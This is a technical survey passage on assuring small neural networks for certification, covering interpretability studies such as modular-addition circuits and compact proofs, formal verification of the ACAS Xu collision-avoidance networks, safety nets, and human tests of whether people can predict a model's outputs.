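The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, so the explanation is approximate. Someone could be certain about every sum by running all 12,769 pairs through the network.

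However, understanding the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues detect progress during training that accuracy did not show. The network memorised its training pairs early, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%. By measuring how much the network relied on the five frequencies, they found that the general algorithm had been forming since about pass 1,400. They could not predict when the jump in accuracy would happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later theory of competition between memorising and general circuits correctly predicted two further training effects.

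### Different algorithms for the same task

Similar networks can learn to add in other ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on the same task with 59 numbers. In some, they weakened or switched off attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to decide how much weight each input gets. Networks with full attention tended to add angles as before, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm. Networks with little or no attention tended to use a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out the answer from its direction. The scores for an answer c are

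Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm weak when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint between 2 and 8, even though the sums differ. With 59 numbers and k = 17, two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite, and the factor reduces their scores to less than 3% of the maximum. One Pizza network also used k = 3 and k = 44, which offset this weakness because the same pairs keep 53% and 34% of the maximum there.

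Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from each type of network. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for certain differences between the inputs. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

Both algorithms give the right answer in an intact network, so someone who confused them would still predict its outputs correctly. The mistake would matter if engineers later simplified the network to fit a smaller chip and used the wrong algorithm to predict which sums it would get wrong.

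Many networks fit neither description. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in clear circles, and in deeper networks the share was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that modular-addition networks tend to share a common structure in their output scores. Even if that is true, an assessor can't assume that a retrained network uses the same steps as the old one.

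### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

An explanation of how a network works can reduce the computation needed to prove how accurate it is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

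The networks give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 30 gets about 3.4 times as much as 29 and over 200,000 times as much as 20. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write 102 proof strategies. Each one calculates a lower bound, an accuracy that the network is certain to reach or exceed when every sequence is equally likely. The table shows four of these strategies, with their bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

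| Proof | How it treats the network | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Splits it into three paths and checks simplified sequences | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also groups small numbers together and assumes the worst about them | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Quadratic | Also replaces two parts with rough approximations | About 2 million | 28.3% |

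The cubic proof checks only sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the sequence 5, 40, 12, 30, it checks combinations of 40 and 30 with either 5 or 12. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all of these, it is also right on the original sequence.

The cubic proof saves far more computation over brute force as the sequences get longer. By the growth rates in the paper, going from four numbers to ten would multiply the computation for brute force by about 170 billion and for the cubic proof by about six.

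Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they approximate parts of the network and assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way, which they mostly don't in practice. When Gross and colleagues approximated four connected parts separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect that for many networks, nobody will find a short explanation of why such errors stay small. The guarantee was stronger when the approximation matched a network more closely, so its strength also measures how good the explanation is.

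A bound of 95.31% leaves up to 787,000 sequences on which the network might be wrong, although the true number is about 13,000. The bound doesn't show where the errors are, so it can't support a region claim, such as "the network is always right when the largest number is above 50", unless someone writes a separate proof for that region. It supports a rate claim about service only if all sequences are equally likely in service, or if someone redoes the calculation for the real mix of inputs.

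According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since written compact proofs for modular addition and related operations. They wrote those proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

### Many explanations that pass the tests

An explanation that passes the usual tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation. One had two layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

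The researchers first tried every possible circuit and found 85 that gave perfect answers by themselves. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Working in the other direction, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when the neurons' values changed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

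Larger networks had even more explanations. As the number of neurons per layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer readings. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

These were toy tasks, but Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that very different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour in larger models. In tests on language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low.

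All 85 circuits predict the small network's outputs equally well on the test data, which contained only zeros and ones, sometimes with a little noise. They may disagree elsewhere. For example, these two formulas both compute "exclusive or" perfectly on zeros and ones:

|x₁ − x₂| and min(x₁ + x₂, 2 − x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs are 0.5, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1, so an engineer who chose the wrong one would predict the wrong output.

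One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that lets them do so. Bayat Makou and colleagues give evidence for this view. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections but generally worked on each other's words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

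This reply is convincing for certification if the explanation agrees with the network across the whole operational design domain. An assessor could then use any of the valid explanations, because they would all make the same predictions there. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses formal verification to find circuits that provably agree with the network across a continuous region of inputs.

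### Networks with most connections removed

Developers can train a network that is less tangled instead of untangling an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with language models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

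The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar overall performance.

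Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention component copies this information to the end of the text.

The second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. This suggests two ways to make the model fail. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and produce two closing brackets where one is correct. A very long list should lower the average, because two open brackets among 100 symbols count for a tenth as much as two among 10. Gao and colleagues tried both, and the full model failed as predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed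 on long lists. The explanation correctly predicted failures on inputs unlike those used to find it, which is much better evidence for it than another success on familiar inputs.

Gao and colleagues only partly explained the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set of items. None of the three explanations comes close to covering a whole model. Even for the quotation-mark circuit, the explanation covers nine of the 41 connections between the four main components and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also warn that their main test, which freezes the removed parts at their average values, is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

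Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the whole model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A pump alarm's model is so small that the extra computation would probably be manageable, though their results concern only language models.

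A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models had an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. But one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so knowing each weight's role would not be enough to predict the model's output.

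### Use in certification

None of these studies reports a certification that relied on a recovered algorithm. The closest is *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a preprint that tests whether circuits could support the technical documentation the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Its test case was GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing a sentence with the right person's name.

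Mahale ran the search for circuits with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement for the documentation. Of these, 7,561 produced a statement, and two of those chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. Even if a regulator fixed the most influential setting, 59.4% of pairs would still give different statements.

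The circuits were more consistent than random circuits of the same size, so they contained some information. But unlike the circuits Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, they behaved differently from one another, so they were not just several descriptions of one mechanism. The trial covers one task and one model, which is far larger than the networks Nanda and Gross studied. Still, it suggests developers could pick a convenient circuit as easily as a convenient attribution method.

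An assessor could reduce this risk by asking the developer to fix the settings in advance and to state which inputs should make the model fail. The assessor could then run the complete model on those inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with the brackets.

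## Proving what a small network will do

Formal verification can prove a claim about how a network behaves for every input in a region, even if nobody understands how the network works. It is hardly necessary for the pump's network, because a computer can run that network on all 201,201 possible pairs of readings. But five inputs with 1,000 possible values each have 10¹⁵ combinations, and checking them all at a million runs per second would take about 32 years.

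### Stating the problem for a solver

Engineers write the input range as limits on each input and the property as a condition on the output. For the pump's main region claim, these are:

- Input range: 20 ≤ T ≤ 120 and 11 < V ≤ 20.
- Property: the score is above 0, so the alarm trips.

The solver looks for a reading in this range with a score of 0 or less. If it finds one, the claim is false, and the engineers can confirm this by running the network on that counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the claim is true. It may also run out of time before doing either, but a complete solver always finds a counterexample or a proof if it has enough time.

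### Bounds and case splitting

A tiny network shows how solvers work. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The usual neuron is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose engineers want to know how large y can be.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the smallest and largest possible value at each step. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct, but the upper one is higher than necessary, because y could reach 2 only if each input exceeded the other by 1, which is impossible.

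Case splitting gives the exact answer. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron is off and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first neuron is off and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The maximum is therefore 1. However, splitting on every neuron in a 300-neuron network could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, so solvers are designed to split on as few neurons as possible.

Linear relaxation often makes splitting unnecessary. It encloses each uncertain neuron between straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

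ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting. The lines take into account that both neurons depend on the same difference, which interval bounds ignore.

The lines are not always enough. Consider

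w = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Since the second neuron is subtracted, an upper bound on w needs a line below that neuron's output, with any slope from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 1.5 for w, and a slope of 1 gives 1. The best slope is 0.75, which gives a bound of 0.75. The true maximum is 0.5, and splitting on which input is larger proves it. If x₁ is larger, both neurons are on and w is exactly 0.5. Otherwise the second neuron is off, and w is at most 0.5 because the first neuron's input is at most 0.5.

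### Complete solvers

Most leading solvers combine these methods in a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate bounds with straight lines and stop if the bounds prove the property. If not, they split the problem into a neuron's on and off cases, or divide the input range, and try again on each part. Each part is smaller, so its bounds are tighter and more neurons are certain to be on or off.

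The solver alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2026 verification competition with this approach. "Alpha" refers to tuning the slopes of the lines automatically, and "beta" to including the conditions from each split, such as "x₁ is larger", in the bounds. The solver uses graphics processors to speed up the calculations. Ladner and colleagues' results show how much splitting helps. A deliberately simple competitor that used tuned lines without splitting proved 54 of the 139 true properties in the ACAS Xu set, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 139.

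*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an earlier complete solver, made the ACAS Xu networks a standard test. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the weighted sum it receives and one for the value it passes on. The simplex method can handle everything except the ReLU rule that connects the two. Reluplex lets the variables break this rule at first and then repairs them, splitting on a neuron only after five repairs. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off. Its successor, Marabou, did not compete in 2026, although Marabou's developers contributed one of the problem sets.

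### The ACAS Xu networks

Large commercial aircraft carry a system called TCAS that helps pilots avoid mid-air collisions. ACAS X is its planned successor, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu has five possible outputs, called advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

An early version looked up its advisories in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 networks that needed less than 3 MB in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the approximate time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of both aircraft. It gives each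 advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this can't rule out faults at untested inputs. They used Reluplex to check ten properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours for the 41 |
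| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the output is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the output is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the output is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | Not given |
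| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the output is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| Three other properties about consistent advisories in one region | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |

The researchers did not reject the networks despite the 35 refutations. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. According to Katz and colleagues, this behaviour turned out to be acceptable, which means the property was too strict.

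These running times are now out of date. The 2026 competition used the same ten properties and checked the first four on all 45 networks, making 186 problems. Three solvers each solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. The time limit was 116 seconds per problem, and alpha-beta-CROWN often needed less than three. Some of this improvement comes from faster hardware.

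### The closed loop of aircraft and controller

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output of a single network. None of them requires the aircraft to avoid each other. A system that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would satisfy the rule against advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is ahead, but the aircraft would keep flying almost straight towards the intruder.

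To rule out a collision, a proof has to cover the closed loop. Each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next inputs, and also determines which network runs next. One method, reachability analysis, starts with a set of possible positions and finds every advisory that the networks could output for them. It then calculates where the aircraft could be one step later, and repeats this until the encounter is over. If none of the resulting sets contains a collision, the loop is safe for every starting position in the first set. The calculation overestimates each set slightly, and these errors can accumulate until the sets include collisions that could never happen.

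*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers proved closed-loop properties for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal advisories and VCAS for vertical ones. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, although the standards for the real system allow speeds of up to 600 knots, about five times as fast. Any such proof also depends on assumptions about how the intruder flies and how quickly the aircraft follows each advisory.

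For some control systems, engineers can train another network, called a safety certificate, instead of following the loop step by step. The certificate marks some of the system's states as safe. A solver then checks that no marked state breaks the safety rules and that the controller always moves the system from one marked state to another. If both are true, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe for as long as the model of its motion is accurate. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this type, for systems with two to six state variables. Three solvers solved all 12, proving six and refuting six.

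### Complexity and size

Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The problem is this hard because networks can represent logic puzzles. Let the inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

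ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

outputs 1 if all three are false and 0 if at least one is true. If a condition requires a to be false, 1 − a takes the place of a. A puzzle with 200 such conditions becomes a network with 200 of these neurons, plus some that force the inputs to be exactly 0 or 1. Finding an input for which all 200 output 0 solves the puzzle, so a solver that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle of this kind. The competition includes 100 networks built from such puzzles, with answers known in advance, to check that the solvers are correct.

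NP-completeness describes the hardest cases and doesn't set a maximum size for networks that can be verified. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that it makes verification intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, but the competition results show that this isn't true in general. The table shows alpha-beta-CROWN's 2026 results.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
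|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

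VGGNet-16, the largest network in the table, has no unsolved problems, while the vision transformers, about 2,000 times smaller, have 77. But each VGGNet-16 problem concerned changes to the pixels of a single photograph, and in some only one pixel could change. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distances, angles and speeds, which makes them much more useful for certification.

Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. This part had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

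Measuring how much of an input range makes a network fail is harder than finding one failure. Levy and Perl describe an exact method that divides the range into smaller and smaller parts until it can classify each one. The method took hours on the ACAS Xu networks and did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger ones.

### Trusting a proof

An assessor can check a counterexample by running the network, but a proof depends on the solver being correct. In the competition, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another solver finds a valid counterexample. One solver, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN. Nobody refuted these proofs, but that is little evidence that they are all correct, because the designers of that set had already removed most of the problems with counterexamples. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers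 to other problems.

Two researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write Vibecheck, the solver that came second overall, over two months. The competition found no incorrect answers from it. An assessor would still have good reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on the quality of the solver's code. Some solvers can record the steps of a proof so that a simpler program can check them, and Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require this from competitors.

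Rounding can also undermine a proof. Most solvers work with exact real numbers, while a computer stores only a limited number of digits. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but rounding can still make them output "run" when the exact score is just above 0.

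The solver's own calculations are also subject to rounding error. Reluplex regularly measured its accumulated error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee them. The solver PyRAT is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Engineers can reduce the risk by proving a stronger result than they need. If they can show that rounding on the pump's chip never changes the score by more than 0.01, they can use the solver to prove that the score is always above 0.01, rather than just above zero. They also need to verify the version of the network they install, because reducing the precision of its parameters to fit the chip creates a different network.

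### Choosing what to prove

A solver checks only the properties that someone thinks to write down. A proof that the pump trips above 11 mm/s doesn't show that the alarm fails to protect a very hot pump that vibrates little. The ten ACAS Xu properties also leave many situations unchecked.

Some properties come from general knowledge about the task. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings, with three types of property. The first limits how much the estimate may change when some readings change, the second requires it to move in a consistent direction when certain readings change, and the third requires it to stay within an expected range when the readings are in given ranges. The property was false in 17 of the 62 problems, so such expectations are worth checking. The 2026 competition also included 50 ACAS Xu problems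 labelled "monotonic", and four solvers found counterexamples to every one.

The input range is hard to describe for images. In one set of problems from the competition, a robot's camera moves slightly while the robot identifies objects indoors. The designers of the problems used a detailed 3D map to calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel could take during the movement. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 problems and found counterexamples to six, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The ranges also let each pixel vary independently, so they include many images that no camera could take, and a counterexample may be one of them.

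### Safety nets

If developers already have the correct output for every case, a different design lets them avoid choosing properties. Christensen and colleagues studied it in August 2026, using HCAS and VCAS. They trained networks to reproduce a table of correct advisories, then ran them on every point in the table. Whenever the output was wrong, they stored that point and the correct advisory in a smaller table, the safety net. In use, the system rounds its inputs to the nearest point in the original table and looks for that point in the safety net. It gives the stored advisory if it finds one and otherwise uses the network. The system therefore always gives the correct advisory at the table's points, however poor the network is.

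| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points in the original table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X would need as a table, but HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations than ACAS X. A plain list of the correct advisories for the same points, at one byte each, would take only about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The HCAS networks alone are larger than the HCAS list. The VCAS networks are smaller than the VCAS list, but the safety net is much larger because each stored exception takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB.

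The potential memory savings are greater for the full system. At similar spacing, the table for each part of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points, so even a plain list would need more than a gigabyte, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. A safety net might fit if the networks remained as accurate on the full task, which nobody has shown.

The guarantee covers only the points in the table. HCAS uses 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, a shift of 4.5 degrees moves the intruder's apparent position sideways by nearly 800 feet. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring points instead of rounding.

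An earlier version of the design used formal verification to cover the space between points. It divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network's output agreed with the table throughout each box. Boxes without a proof went into the safety net. The resulting guarantee holds across whole regions of inputs, but the study covered only one combination of aircraft speeds and one value for the time until the closest approach.

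Safety nets suit networks that compress a complete table of known answers. Any error in the table remains in the combined system. The pump engineers can't use the design for their whole alarm, because nobody knows the correct output for every pair of readings.

### Proving an explanation

A proof shows what a network will do but not why. If a solver proves that the pump trips above 11 mm/s, the engineers still don't know what the network does at 10.9 or whether it relies on something sensible. An explanation can help them choose what to prove next. Gross and colleagues used an explanation to shorten the proof itself, and engineers can also use a solver to check an explanation.

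The rule extracted from the pump's network was "trip if V exceeds 11, or if T exceeds 90 and V exceeds 7". The network probably doesn't switch at exactly these values, so the engineers could leave narrow gaps around them and ask the solver to prove four claims:

- The pump trips whenever V is above 11.
- The pump trips whenever T is above 92 and V is above 7.5.
- The pump runs whenever V is below 6.5.
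- The pump runs whenever T is below 88 and V is below 10.5.

Together, these claims cover 96% of the range of readings. If the solver proves them all, anyone can use the rule to predict the network's output with certainty outside the gaps. If a claim is false, the counterexample is a reading where the rule is wrong. The engineers can also recheck the same four claims each time they retrain the network, whereas someone would have to read a new explanation.

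The rule implied that the alarm would not trip at 118 °C and 3 mm/s, but this might have been a mistake in the explanation. Proving that the pump runs whenever V is below 6.5 would also show that the network does behave this way, at every temperature up to 120 °C, and that the engineers need to correct the network.

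## Testing whether people can predict the model

Even if a solver proves that the extracted rule matches the pump's network, an assessor who misreads the rule will expect the wrong output. If a safety case relies on people to predict the model, its developers need evidence that those people can do it.

### How to run the test

Suppose the pump engineers want to know whether assessors can predict the network from the rule "trip if V exceeds 11, or if T exceeds 90 and V exceeds 7". They could run a simulatability test in five steps:

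1. Set aside 40 pairs of readings as test cases and never use them as examples.
2. Divide the participants into two groups at random. Show both groups the same 16 example readings with the network's outputs, but show the rule to only one group.
3. Give everyone the test readings without the outputs and ask what the network will do.
4. Show a reading with its output, change one value and ask for the new output. For example, the pump trips at T = 95, V = 8. What happens if the temperature falls to 85?
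5. Compare the two groups' scores. The difference estimates how much the rule helped.

The group without the rule is necessary because people can learn a lot from examples alone. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) added a third group, which saw an explanation unrelated to the model, in case any extra picture made people pay closer attention. They also tested each participant with only one type of explanation, because people who take the test first without an explanation and then with one may improve through practice.

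A local explanation can reveal the output that participants are supposed to predict. LIME's formula, for example, comes with the model's predicted probability for that case. Researchers avoid this problem by explaining some cases and testing people on others. Participants can keep the pump's rule in front of them during the test, as an assessor would at work, because they still have to apply it to each reading.

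The test should also include some unfamiliar cases. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, tests predictions on inputs that differ systematically from the examples, because people can often predict a model's output on familiar inputs without understanding the model. For the pump, a good unfamiliar case would be a very high temperature with little vibration.

### The baseline trap

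Suppose the network trips in 90 of 100 test cases. A participant who knows nothing about the network can score 90% by always answering "trip". Another participant uses the rule and correctly predicts 83 of the 90 trips and 9 of the 10 runs. This participant scores 92%, so the rule seems to have added almost nothing.

Averaging the scores for the two outputs reveals the difference:

balanced score = ½ × (share of trips predicted correctly + share of runs predicted correctly).

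The first participant now scores 50% and the second 91%. The engineers could instead choose test cases with equal numbers of trips and runs.

Knowledge of pumps can also inflate the score. If the network is right 98% of the time, an experienced operator can score about 98% by answering what a good alarm would do. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* prevented this by using equal numbers of four kinds of case. For the pump, these would be correct trips, false alarms, correct runs and missed overloads. An operator who always answers what a good alarm would do then scores only 50%. For the questions about changed inputs, Hase and Bansal made sure half of the changes left the output the same.

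A balanced test measures understanding, but it doesn't show how often people will predict correctly in service, where the cases are not balanced. A good alarm may also make too few mistakes for a balanced test. The engineers would then have to rely on the comparison between groups and make sure that both groups know the same amount about pumps.

### Tests with tables, text and images

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of their models, a network with two layers of 50 neurons, used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Another classified film reviews as positive or negative.

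One study compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, short rules that usually hold near the input (Anchor), similar cases (prototypes), small changes to the input that change the output, and a combination of all four. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted 70.7% of the model's outputs for tabular data and 62.7% for reviews.

LIME raised participants' accuracy on tabular data by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), and prototypes raised accuracy on changed inputs by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18). No other method clearly helped for either type of data or either type of question. The combination improved accuracy on tabular data by only 0.3 points, so giving people more information didn't necessarily help them. These results are tentative because the study made 20 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance alone. Even with LIME's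 estimated gain, the average participant would get nearly one in five predictions wrong.

A correct explanation may not help people predict the model's output. In one case, the model rated "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The test then replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so participants couldn't use it to tell that the output would become negative.

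Colin and colleagues ran a much larger test with images, recruiting 1,150 people online. They studied five images with the network's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images, and repeated this twice with other images. Depending on their group, participants saw the study images with no explanation, an irrelevant map or a map from one of six attribution methods. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three rounds.

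| Task | No explanation | Irrelevant map | Best attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.8% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

The husky network had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The maps highlighted the background, and once people noticed this they could predict many of the outputs. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of the image the network uses, but not which feature of that part matters. For example, if a map highlights the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the network is using their shape, colour or something else. In support of this, the maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

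The best method also depended on the task. Maps of plain gradients were the most useful for leaves but among the least useful for huskies. Developers often rank attribution methods by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how much the output changes. This ranking did not predict which maps would help people, so it can't replace a test with people.

### Tests with written rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested material closer to the pump's rule in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They extended Narayanan and colleagues' experiments, which used imaginary aliens. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. Participants predicted an output, checked a suggested output, or judged whether changing one input would make a suggested output right or wrong.

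Longer rules mostly slowed participants down. Each extra line added about one second to the time they took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Neither had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

The type of question made a larger difference. Questions about a changed input took 9 to 21 seconds longer than direct predictions, and the odds of a correct answer were 31% to 82% lower, depending on the experiment. If 90% of people could answer the direct question, odds this much lower would mean that 62% to 86% could answer the question about a changed input. An assessor who can predict what the alarm does at a given reading may therefore be much worse at predicting what it does when a thermometer fails, so the engineers should test both.

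The way rules are written may also affect how well people can predict a model. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 66 students predicted the outputs of several rule-based models. They were least accurate with an ordered list connected by "else if", the form that CORELS uses. The paper suggests that the order made the list harder to follow, but the models also contained different rules, so the cause is uncertain.

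### Checking every possible behaviour

Predicting one output at a time is easier than judging everything a system might do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested the harder task with signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how values change over time. For example, G[0,60](V < 11) means that vibration stays below 11 for the first 60 seconds. With F in place of G, the formula means that vibration is below 11 at some point in that time.

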